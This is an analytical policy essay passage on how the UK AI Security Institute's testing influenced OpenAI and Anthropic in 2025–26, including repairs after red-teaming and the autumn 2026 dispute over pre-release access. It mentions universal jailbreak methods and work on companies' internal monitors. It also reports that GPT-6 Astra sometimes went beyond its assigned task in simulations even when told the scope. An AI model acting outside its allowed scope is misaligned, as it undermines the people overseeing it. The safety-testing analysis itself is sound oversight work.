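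According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger by the end. After the repairs, AISI could still find universal attacks, but developing them took longer, required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

Anthropic also credits the institutes with questioning how much evidence it needed about its safeguards, how it monitored models after release, and how quickly it could respond to a problem. These questions may have affected more decisions than any single fix did, but Anthropic doesn't name any decision it changed because of them.

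NIST said the repairs were concrete security improvements that resulted from CAISI's research. A year earlier, when the companies signed their first agreements, NIST had said only that its institute planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. The 2025 accounts show that the companies acted on at least some of this feedback.

### How many faults and how many repairs

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI, working with OpenAI and Anthropic, found "dozens" of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity work. It also mentions 62,000 vulnerabilities from a separate exercise on AI agents with the security company Gray Swan. Raconteur appears to describe the same exercise, but it calls the 62,000 "harmful behaviours" and says they came from 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models, which would be a success rate of about 3.4%. Thousands of those successes could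 have exploited a single weakness, so the figure does not show how many separate faults there were or how many the developers fixed.

The science department's annual report for 2025–26 doesn't settle the matter either. DSIT (2026) counted the models AISI had tested and said it had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers, but its performance report gave no count of vulnerabilities or repairs. DSIT placed AISI's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", and the only key indicator for that outcome was the share of adults who had come across potentially harmful content online. That indicator would change little however many faults AISI persuaded developers to fix.

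The effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards is a better measure of improvement than the number of models or successful attacks. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that AISI's testers needed 40 times longer than before to get past safeguards. Md Raz, a New York University doctoral student who studies AI and cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that commercial models were getting harder to break with each release.

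AISI probably contributed to this, but the companies were also doing their own research, paying other testers and rewarding people who reported flaws. The comparison with earlier models can't separate these causes. It would be fairer to compare models that AISI had attacked at length with similar models that it had not, although developers that invest in AISI's testing also tend to invest in their own safeguards.

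### Repairs and findings in 2026

By May 2026, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its red-team leader, Xander Davies, told The New York Times that month that when his team reports a problem, the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us".

Government testers could not always verify developers' fixes. For example, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. A developer can therefore respond to every report without anyone outside the company knowing whether its changes worked.

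AISI also moved on to harder targets. In February 2026 it announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July it described work on the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch their own AI systems. AISI could not have tested these monitors from outside, which suggests that the companies found its earlier work useful enough to give it more access.

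OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a better test of AISI's influence over a release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules on dangerous abilities, defines that level. OpenAI made expensive changes before the launch. In August, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported that it also delayed public access.

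Both reports connect these steps to the model's abilities and OpenAI's own rating. Outside testers may have supplied some of the evidence, but OpenAI wrote the rules and decided when Astra had met them.

*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the launch by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that the model sometimes went beyond its task in AISI's simulations, even when explicitly told what was in scope. These actions included the simulated software attacks that AISI described in its own post 25 days after the release. Since Futurum Group discussed AISI's finding alongside OpenAI's launch material, OpenAI probably knew about it beforehand and released the model anyway.

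OpenAI may have considered AISI's findings and still decided to release the model, since the unwanted actions occurred in a minority of simulated cases and OpenAI may have thought its monitoring would catch them. There is also no sign that AISI asked for a delay. But if AISI had enough leverage to hold back a major release, a worrying result on the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed would have been a natural occasion to use it.

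Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in every setting. The note on this change does not attribute it to AISI. Adding a clearer warning to a safety report is in any case easy for a developer, although publishing an outside tester's unfavorable results can hurt its business if customers read them.

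### Releases delayed, narrowed or stopped

Neither company's 2025 account mentions delaying, narrowing or abandoning a release because of an AISI finding. Nor does DSIT's performance report, or the title or summary of any of the more than 90 posts listed on AISI's blog up to late October 2026. The documented changes traceable to AISI's testing are repairs and, if AISI found the attack in question, Anthropic's redesign.

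Claude Mythos Preview was the best-known restricted release of 2026, and the public evidence suggests that Anthropic decided to restrict it without AISI's influence. The New York Times attributes the decision to the company's own fears about cyberattacks, and AISI published its results only after the announcement, though it may have told Anthropic something privately before then. Other restrictions that year followed orders or requests from the US government.

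The British government has made broader claims. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents AISI's testing as informing deployment decisions, and its announcement (UK government, 2025) said AISI was already helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use. The claim about fixing vulnerabilities fits the 2025 accounts, but the claim about deployment is harder to assess, because a company can consider a finding before a launch and still make the decision it would have made without it.

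The AI Security Institute's methods suggest how its testing could cause a delay. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes three tiers of tests. The first is mostly automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If it produces a worrying result, specialists spend another one to two weeks studying the model by hand. A serious result at that stage can lead to the third tier, which takes several weeks and may include experiments with human volunteers.

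A model that raised concerns at every stage could therefore need well over a month of testing. A developer that had planned to launch after two weeks would have to choose between launching on schedule and waiting for the results. If it waited despite preferring to launch, that would show AISI had some leverage, even if the results were reassuring.

In 2024, AISI was also trying to define capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger particular precautions. If a developer had agreed to a threshold in advance, AISI could use a test result to show that the agreed precautions were due. Without such an agreement, a developer could respond to AISI's warning that a model is dangerous by saying it isn't dangerous enough to justify a delay. AISI thought at the time that the science was too immature to certify a model as safe, and the same uncertainty makes it harder to insist that a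 model is too dangerous to release.

### Whether developers would have found the faults anyway

A developer might have made the same repair without the government test that preceded it. OpenAI's staff and other testers had spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards in three separate campaigns. Suppose AISI reported 12 faults, and these other testers would have found nine of them before any attacker did. AISI would then have prevented three faults from remaining open and sped up the repair of the other nine. The faster repairs could still matter a great deal if they came before launch instead of after.

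OpenAI and AISI both describe the benefits of outside testing cautiously and without figures. OpenAI says outside analysis helps it spot issues it "might otherwise miss", and AISI wrote in 2024 that independent tests give a fuller picture than developers "may find themselves".

The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent are fairly good evidence that government testers add something. CAISI's attack worked after the product's release, so OpenAI's own testing had apparently not led the company to block it. The attack also required people who understood both conventional hacking and AI agents. A private firm might have assembled such a team, but no other tester is known to have reported the attack first.

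The evidence from AISI's biological testing is more ambiguous because AISI had privileged access. OpenAI notes that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to reach. An attacker would therefore have been less likely to exploit them before OpenAI noticed. But few outsiders could have found these failures, so if OpenAI's own staff had missed them, they might have stayed in the system for a long time.

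Many people besides AISI look for ordinary jailbreaks. The New York Times mentions academics in Italy who used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model. AISI likely contributes more on faults that take weeks of work and inside knowledge to find.

Testing can also change a developer's behaviour before testers find anything. The 2024 AISI paper calls independent evaluation "a critical part of incentivising best efforts" on safety. A company that expects a skilled team to attack its safeguards has a reason to fix the obvious problems first. Those fixes would not appear in a list of AISI's findings, so the public record could understate AISI's influence. A company could also do less testing of its own because it expects AISI to do the work.

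### Changes that nobody has reported

Until the end of 2025, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some changes will therefore be missing from the public record, probably most often the burdensome ones. A company gains much more by announcing that it fixed a flaw in one business day than by revealing that a government found its new model unready. If the company never announced a launch date, outsiders can't see that it delayed the launch.

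The lack of a reported delay is still some evidence that AISI doesn't often delay releases. If its findings had delayed three releases, and each delay had a 30% chance of becoming public, the chance that all three stayed secret would be 0.7³, or about 34%. With ten delays, it would be below 3%. On these assumptions, it is unlikely that AISI often delays releases but quite possible that it has done so once or twice. If companies and officials keep secrets better than this, the lack of reports is weaker evidence.

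The records that would settle the matter mostly exist already, or could be created cheaply:

- AISI's dated reports to each developer, with the repair that followed and the result of any retest.
- The developer's own list of known faults on the day each report arrived.
- The planned launch date before AISI reported, the actual date, and the reasons the company recorded for any change.
- Every recommendation that the developer rejected, with its estimate of what accepting would have cost.

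The developer's list of known faults would be the best evidence on the counterfactual question. If the company had found 40 faults and AISI found 12, nine of which were already on the company's list, AISI added three. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of faults, 40 × 12 ÷ 9, or about 53. Since the two teams found 43 different faults between them, around ten would remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams searched independently. If both started with the obvious faults, their findings would overlap more than they would by chance, and more than ten faults would remain.

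The rejected recommendations would be the best evidence of AISI's leverage. If developers accepted nearly all the cheap recommendations and almost none of the expensive ones, AISI would look like an adviser they value but follow when it suits them. If they also accepted some that they had first resisted because of cost, the next question would be what changed their minds. AISI could publish these figures for all developers combined, after a delay of about a year, without giving attackers a usable description of any weakness.

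## When access was late, refused or restored

AISI's trouble getting access to models began well before the autumn of 2026. According to press reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute cited in 2024, three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it wanted. In 2025, a dispute arose over when Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI.

The decision rule, b + p × s > c, offers a simple explanation of the 2024 cases. AISI was six months old, so developers had little reason to expect much from its tests, and ministers had no penalty to impose. Even a modest burden was therefore enough to put a company off. Two years later most leading developers were sharing their models early, presumably because they valued the tests more or worried more about refusing. The trouble in 2026 came mainly from c, the burden of cooperating, and much of it came from Washington.

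Close to a launch, late access to a model can have the same effect as refused access. AISI's first tier of tests takes one to two weeks. If a model arrives five days before launch, testers can attack its safeguards but will probably not finish the tier. If it arrives the day after launch, they can still find faults for the developer to fix, but their results can no longer affect the launch.

### Washington's claim to see models first

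On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework for early access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Under the order, a developer could give the US government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials would help the developer choose those partners.

The order ruled out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also described the framework as voluntary. In the RUSI commentary, Hurel called the arrangement a "preview of the preview". Hurel also pointed out that Trump signed the order on the day Anthropic announced it was widening access to Mythos, so the company was sharing its model with more foreigners just as its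 own government was asking for access first.

The order mentions neither Britain nor AISI. It doesn't forbid developers from sharing a model with AISI during the 30 days, but a developer could easily conclude that AISI was one of the "other trusted partners" and should wait. Outsiders cannot easily check how officials applied the framework to allied testers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described growing concern about how little the administration had disclosed about its AI security framework.

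If AISI waited for the US review to finish, the testing time it lost would depend on the launch date. If the US review took the full 30 days and AISI then needed two weeks for its first tier, the developer would need a nearly finished model 44 days before launch. If the developer launched 35 days after the US review began, AISI would have only five days to test. If the US review took only a week, AISI might lose no testing time.

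The order makes c in the decision rule depend on the date, because Washington's displeasure raises c only while the US review is under way. A developer might therefore withhold a model from AISI during the review and hand it over afterwards. Such a developer still wants AISI's tests, and Britain could get AISI the model in time by persuading Washington to finish the review sooner.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, was involved in several restrictions that year. Axios reported that it was one of the two offices that asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, was also among the officials who told CAISI, an American tester, to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo, which cited the Wall Street Journal. This happened before anyone reported that the office was limiting what a British tester could see. A general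 wish to control information about what the models could do is therefore a more likely motive than hostility to Britain.

### Two launches in the first week of September

On 1 September, Anthropic released two versions of one new model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 went on general sale with extra safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards and was available only to vetted users.

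About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before release. The 2024 reports cast doubt on that claim. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said only that this was a first for Anthropic.

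OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's launch. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested Astra before its release and still worked closely with Anthropic. Ministers clearly preferred to talk about the model AISI had been able to test.

AISI could have used Anthropic's new model, Fable 5.1, from 1 September like any other customer. But it had missed the weeks before launch, when Anthropic could most easily have changed the safeguards, and it lacked the version that would have shown most directly what the model could do for an attacker.

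Anthropic had other outside testers. METR had ten business days with the model, including its visible reasoning, to judge how far it could automate AI research. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours of attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak, and the few working exploits it obtained needed help from a second, weaker model. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker.

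These tests covered much of what AISI might have done on safeguards, which lowers b for that part of its work. They were a poorer substitute for its measurements of cyber ability, because Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs were trying to get past Fable's protections, while AISI would have wanted to know what the model could do without them. Anthropic tested this itself, and in one test Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. A second opinion from AISI would have been worth having on a result like this.

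### Why Anthropic held back and OpenAI did not

Anthropic has not explained its decision. Its most informative public statement was a sentence in its launch announcement, quoted by Stan, which said it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners". The announcement came three weeks before anyone reported a White House request. It shows that American officials had a role in deciding which foreign partners got Mythos 5.1, but not that they had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI in particular.

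Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to be careful with those officials. The June export controls had cut off every customer from its two newest models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the controls and promised US government testers expanded early access to the company's models and safeguards. It also offered them help from Anthropic's technical staff and a "significant" allocation of computing power. Anthropic was still discussing with the government which foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

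OpenAI had accepted limits on GPT-5.6 in June, but officials had not switched off a product it was already selling. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each company values AISI's testing at 5 and puts the ordinary burden at 3, and that retaliation from Washington would add 20 to that burden. If Anthropic put the chance of retaliation at one in two, its expected burden would rise to 13, well above the 5 it gained from testing. If OpenAI put the chance at one in 20, its expected burden would rise only to 4, and it would still share its model. The two companies could therefore have valued AISI equally but acted differently because they had different experiences with Washington.

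The kind of release may have mattered too. OpenAI was about to offer Astra widely, so keeping it from AISI would have gained Washington only a few days. Anthropic, by contrast, was restricting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way after a US review, and AISI was still allowed to test it.

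The June order may explain that difference. Agencies had until 1 August to design their framework, so officials may have had no settled rule about allied testers when AISI received Mythos 5. AISI's best-known test of that model took place in late July, more than six weeks after its launch, so it is weak evidence about access before release. None of this explains Astra, which OpenAI launched after the 60 days had passed. The two September launches could have followed one rule only if the US government finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it afterwards. Nobody has published the dates needed to check this.

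Ticong also raises AISI's July 2026 incident. Anthropic afterwards paused some of its external cyber evaluations, and AISI's own pause was still in force when Mythos 5.1 came out. AISI could therefore offer less of the testing that mattered most for such a model, which made a refusal more likely even without Washington's involvement.

This is weak as a complete explanation. An OpenAI model had taken part in the same incident, and OpenAI still shared Astra. Anthropic had also let several private firms attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, so it was not opposed to outside testing in general. And a pause in cyber tests is no reason to withhold a model from AISI's biologists.

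Coordination with the US government is the most likely main cause, given Anthropic's announcement and what had happened to the company in June. The July incident may have made the decision easier. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software sooner if it regulated online speech less heavily. If officials in Washington agreed, disputes unrelated to AI testing could limit AISI's access, and improving its testing would not help.

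### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. According to Reuters, the report relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Stan writes that an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

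The press reports disagree on the order of events. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House's instruction had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian report of the later reversal, also put the request first, but dated Washington's decision to late September. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI on 1 September, so a request made in late September cannot have caused the restriction.

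Either officials had asked earlier than the press knew, or Anthropic acted on its own reading of what they wanted. The senior official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model", which makes an earlier request more likely. If the official was right, the policy also applied to Astra, and OpenAI either satisfied it before AISI's tests began or ignored it.

It is also unclear which models the request affected. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request to these launches and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had withheld from AISI in a month. But all three models were already on public sale when Politico's story appeared, so AISI could use them as anyone else could. If the request concerned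 these models, the harm was done before they launched, but if it concerned models still in development, AISI may have lost very little by the time Washington reversed its position.

A security review of the kind Washington described would only delay Britain's access to the model. But a remark by President Trump suggests a deeper objection. According to Kommersant, he had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. If officials regarded AISI as one of those organisations, a finished US review would not have satisfied them, and the request to wait would have been a polite refusal.

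### Seventeen days, or longer

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which has become the usual figure for the length of the interruption. However, this is the time between two newspaper stories. The request was made an unknown number of days before the first story, and officials may have withdrawn it some time before the second.

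The gap was probably longer for Mythos 5.1. The press reported the reversal on 11 October, 40 days after the model's launch. AISI evidently had the model by 23 October, because the analysis it published that day included results for Mythos 5.1. It therefore waited at most 52 days after the launch, and somewhat less given the time its researchers needed to run their simulations. If AISI received the model before 11 October, access had resumed before the press reported it.

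Anthropic thus in effect refused AISI access to Mythos 5.1 for the launch and only delayed its research. Researchers could still learn how the model behaved, but the British government had no findings of its own to report on the day American companies began using it.

The Next Web had suggested in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. That launch was Opus 5.5, but the uncertainty about the September request makes it a poor test. The next Mythos model is a clearer one. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 that autumn, so access had resumed, at least from the company that had withheld it. How long AISI had with the model, and whether American testers had gone first, is not public.

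Some of these events are much better documented than others:

| Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The US government may have models up to 30 days before other partners | Published text of the executive order |
| Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before launch | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times; AISI's director later acknowledged a lack of access |
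| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before launch | A Cabinet Office spokesperson |
| The White House asked two developers to make AISI wait | One unnamed source and one unnamed US official in Politico; an unnamed British official in Bloomberg |
| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph, with no immediate comment from the administration or the companies |
| British lobbying brought about the reversal | The Telegraph |

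The claims about motive are the weakest. An unnamed American official had reason to present the request as routine, and anyone in London who spoke to the Telegraph had reason to present the reversal as a British success.

### What brought the reversal about

Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, credits the restored access to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. He says AISI regained access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though Politico's account of the request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Burnham had also met Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before the request became public. It is not known whether they discussed AISI.

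Lobbying fits the timing and is the only reported cause. But several other things had changed by 11 October. American policy on AI safety was becoming stricter. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times said the president's opposition to binding safety requirements appeared to be shifting. An administration that wanted to hear about more failures had less reason to delay a capable tester's access.

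AISI had also announced, on 1 October, that it had made its cyber tests more secure after the July incident. Ten days later Washington, whose stated worry was security, let AISI have the models again. No report connects the two events, and the White House may never have read AISI's announcement. But Narayan would have found it much harder to argue in August, just after the incident, that Britain was a safe place for an unreleased model.

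Britain does not seem to have secured the reversal by promising lighter regulation. According to Butcher, Narayan was due to say in a speech the next day that AI companies must improve their security and could not regulate themselves. He was also to announce stricter rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure.

AISI's expertise could have helped in two ways. It gave Narayan something to offer, since Washington benefits from tests that Britain pays for. It also explains why AISI had any access to restore, when most allied governments had no regular supply of unreleased models that the White House could interrupt.

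The European Union's experience is a rough check on whether diplomacy would have been enough without testing expertise. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, and it still did not have Mythos 5.1. European officials had lobbied for longer than British officials but obtained an older model, and obtained it later. The comparison slightly favours a role for expertise, but other differences could also explain the outcome. Britain is a closer intelligence partner of the United States than the EU is, and the EU regulates AI companies in ways that American officials dislike.

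A fairer comparison would be with a close ally whose institute is weak, such as Canada or Australia, but neither is known to have had the same kind of pre-release access. If one of them had lost that access in September and regained it in October by asking, AISI's skill would look unimportant.

Diplomacy was therefore probably the immediate cause of the reversal, and AISI's record probably made the diplomacy easier. It is impossible to say how much easier without knowing what Narayan told the Americans. A dated note of the conversations would help show this, especially if it recorded US officials asking for AISI's results or CAISI staff arguing for AISI's return. If it dealt mainly with the alliance, trade or intelligence, the case that expertise influenced the reversal would be much weaker.

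### How far the interruption supports each view

Someone who expects AISI's influence to last would point out that access soon returned to normal. OpenAI gave the institute its most powerful model in the same week that Anthropic did not, and neither company said it wanted to stop working with AISI. Once the obstacle in Washington was gone, Anthropic supplied its next Mythos model before release, even though no British law required it to and AISI had published an unflattering report on Mythos 5 in August. On this view, AISI's relationships with the companies were strong enough to survive even an intervention by the US government.

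A sceptic would reply that AISI's people and methods stayed much the same from August to October, while it lost and regained access. Washington's attitude did change, so on this view it determined AISI's access. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex drew a harsher conclusion when the news about Mythos 5.1 broke, writing that an institute which depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits.

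The decision rule shows that much of this is compatible. Call the ordinary burden of cooperating c and the extra burden of displeasing Washington w. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of Washington and shared Mythos 5.2 once the objection had gone, then

c < b + p × s < c + w

Anthropic was willing to cooperate under normal conditions (the left-hand inequality), which supports the optimists. But whatever it gained from AISI was not worth a quarrel with its own government (the right-hand inequality), and this supports the sceptics. With an ordinary burden of 3 and a w of 20, the left side of the decision rule could be anywhere between 3 and 23. The autumn's events give little indication of where the true value lies in this wide range.

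They do count against the idea that years of joint work had given developers too much to lose by leaving AISI. Anthropic had worked with the institute at least as closely as any other developer, yet it left AISI out of a major launch without complaining publicly. It may have complained in private, or judged that good relations with Washington were worth a few weeks' delay. If it expected AISI to get the model eventually, it was giving up only part of b, and a short interruption would not show how it would act if the loss were permanent.

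A burden unrelated to Washington would be a better test of AISI's own standing. AISI's August report on Mythos 5 was only a mild test, because it embarrassed AISI as well as Anthropic. A harder test would be an AISI finding that threatened a profitable launch when the White House had no view on whether the company should listen.

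## Whether legal powers would make the influence durable

If AISI's findings threatened a profitable launch and the US government had no view, British law would not stop the company from refusing to let AISI test its next release. A legal penalty for refusing might. Political scientists have also studied how a government can get much of the benefit of a law without passing it, by showing that it is ready to do so.

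### The shadow of hierarchy

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, argued in the 1990s that governments and private groups negotiate more successfully when the government could impose an answer if the talks failed. He called this the "shadow of hierarchy". *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) describes its usual form, in which legislators threaten companies with an unwelcome law unless they change their behaviour. A company may then do most of what the law would have required, because it can choose the details and avoid something stricter.

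Some of the evidence comes from studies of American industrial pollution. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership of conservation groups to gauge the threat of new regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to cut their toxic emissions. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a voluntary chemical industry programme with no real penalties for members who fell short. Its members improved more slowly than companies outside it. Both results fit the theory, though neither study is a clean experiment, since conservation groups also pressure companies in other ways.

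In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American organisations that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Heavy inspection made the organisations more likely to keep the promise, but making it under an explicit threat of punishment made them less likely to. If AI developers behave the same way, ministers would gain more from being generally ready to legislate than from threatening one company over one model.

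### When a threat is enough

The decision rule, b + p × s > c, shows how a threat can influence a developer. In an example with invented numbers, a developer values AISI's testing at 10.

| Situation | b + p × s | Burden (c) | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal conditions | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Political pressure raises the burden | 10 | 14 | No |
| The same pressure, with a 0.3 chance of a penalty of 20 | 16 | 14 | Yes |
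| The same British threat, but the US forbids the transfer | 16 | 96 | No |
| A certain British penalty of 50, but the US forbids the transfer | 60 | 96 | No |

The third case doesn't require an existing statute. The 20 could be what a strict testing law would cost the company, and the 0.3 could be the chance, p, that refusing access would lead to that law. The company would then keep giving access only while it believed p was above 0.2, because 10 + 20p has to exceed 14.

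The threat's strength depends on how much a refusal changes the chance of a law. If refusing raises it from 10% to 40%, p is 0.3 and the threat works. After a serious accident, Parliament might be 60% likely to legislate even if the company cooperated, and a refusal might raise that only to 65%. The threat would then add only 1, and the company would refuse. A company therefore has as little reason to cooperate in the meantime when ministers seem certain to legislate as when they seem certain not to.

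The last two cases assume that punishment for breaking an American ban would cost the company 100 and that the company sees a 90% chance of being punished, which adds 90 to the ordinary burden of 6. Britain cannot match this by raising its own penalty, because a company can leave Britain and lose only its British sales, whereas the United States can threaten its whole business. If the British market is worth 50 to the company, no British penalty can cost it more than 50 in the long run, and even a certain loss of 50 brings the left side only to 60.

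### Britain's unused threat

British ministers have kept legislation possible in 2026 without committing to it. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, though he defended the voluntary system, eWeek reported. By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

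Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October, just after Washington dropped its September request, that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He credited talks with the companies and the US government, not any legal power, with keeping AISI's early access. He was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. His examples concerned reporting near misses and learning from past incidents, and none would have required a developer to submit a model.

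The clause the government tabled that month went much further. Smith, who opposes it, describes powers to inspect AI companies, test their systems and order them to run tests themselves, with sanctions for those that refuse. Under the bill, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model, even if the developer has no office in Britain.

That fits awkwardly with AISI's work, because a company could argue that the power does not cover a model before release, when nobody in Britain is using it. Officials could reply that an earlier model had already made the company a critical supplier. Unless the final wording settles the point, the dispute might still be unresolved when the model is released.

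The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and 26 October was probably the only real chance to debate it. Three weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's framework.

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he reasoned that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that a British law could cause Britain to lose access to technology it needs. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called on developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release.

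Reynolds' position is compatible with a narrow power over suppliers to critical infrastructure. The prime minister has also left open acting before international talks finish. But a developer that heard a cabinet minister explain why a testing law would harm Britain had good reason to lower its estimate of p.

### The EU's powers and its wait for Mythos

The European Union has the powers that Britain lacks. Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act let the AI Office demand documents, require access to a model and bring in independent experts to evaluate it. Yet EU officials spent much of 2026 pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company told them it would have to consult the US administration.

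Timing is part of the explanation. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, as GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes. In spring 2026, officials could therefore ask for Mythos but could not yet fine anyone for refusing.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks after enforcement of the AI Act became possible, but the talks had begun months earlier, and ENISA does not hold the AI Office's powers. The Act may have made Anthropic a little keener to settle the matter, but it is hard to claim a larger effect.

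Another weakness of the Act is that it covers only models that a company places on the EU market. A company that considers a model too dangerous to sell, and gives it only to selected American organisations, can argue that the model is not on that market. Regulators could then lack a clear right to see the models that worry them most. British law could avoid this problem by requiring any developer that sells one frontier model in Britain to submit all its frontier models for testing.

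A right of access would also have to specify what access includes. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but RUSI's commentary notes that the code does not define the phrase. A company could offer a week of ordinary prompting and call that appropriate, while AISI would want a version of the model with reduced safeguards and an explanation of how the filters work.

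### What Washington got from the June export controls

The US government had no testing law, but it obtained more from Anthropic than the EU did. It issued its order on 12 June, three days after the company launched Fable 5. According to RUSI, the government justified the order by citing its concern for "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase from American export law, and a disagreement with Anthropic over a possible jailbreak. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, so it lost sales at home as well as abroad.

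The Next Web reports that the administration restored access only after weeks of negotiations. During those weeks, Anthropic and the White House began working on a framework for judging how severe a model's flaws are. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised US government testers wider access, staff time and computing power.

Anthropic seems to have made these promises to get its models back on sale. It might have made some of them anyway, since the executive order of 2 June had already asked developers for early access. But Anthropic had worked voluntarily with the American centre since 2024, and it offered markedly more after 19 days of being unable to sell its two newest products. Of the events of 2026, this comes closest to leverage in the strict sense, and the government gained that leverage by stopping a company from selling its products.

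An export control is effective, even though it gives nobody a right to test a model, because the company loses revenue every day until it satisfies the government. A company that defies a testing duty, by contrast, can keep selling during the legal dispute. Britain's nearest equivalent to an export control would be the power to restrict access that Howse describes, which could stop sales only in Britain.

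The June controls also show the risks of giving a government such a power. The order cut off paying customers and allied governments because of one disputed flaw, and the officials who issued it had published no standard for Anthropic to meet. A British power to stop sales would be easier to defend if it came with written criteria and a right of appeal.

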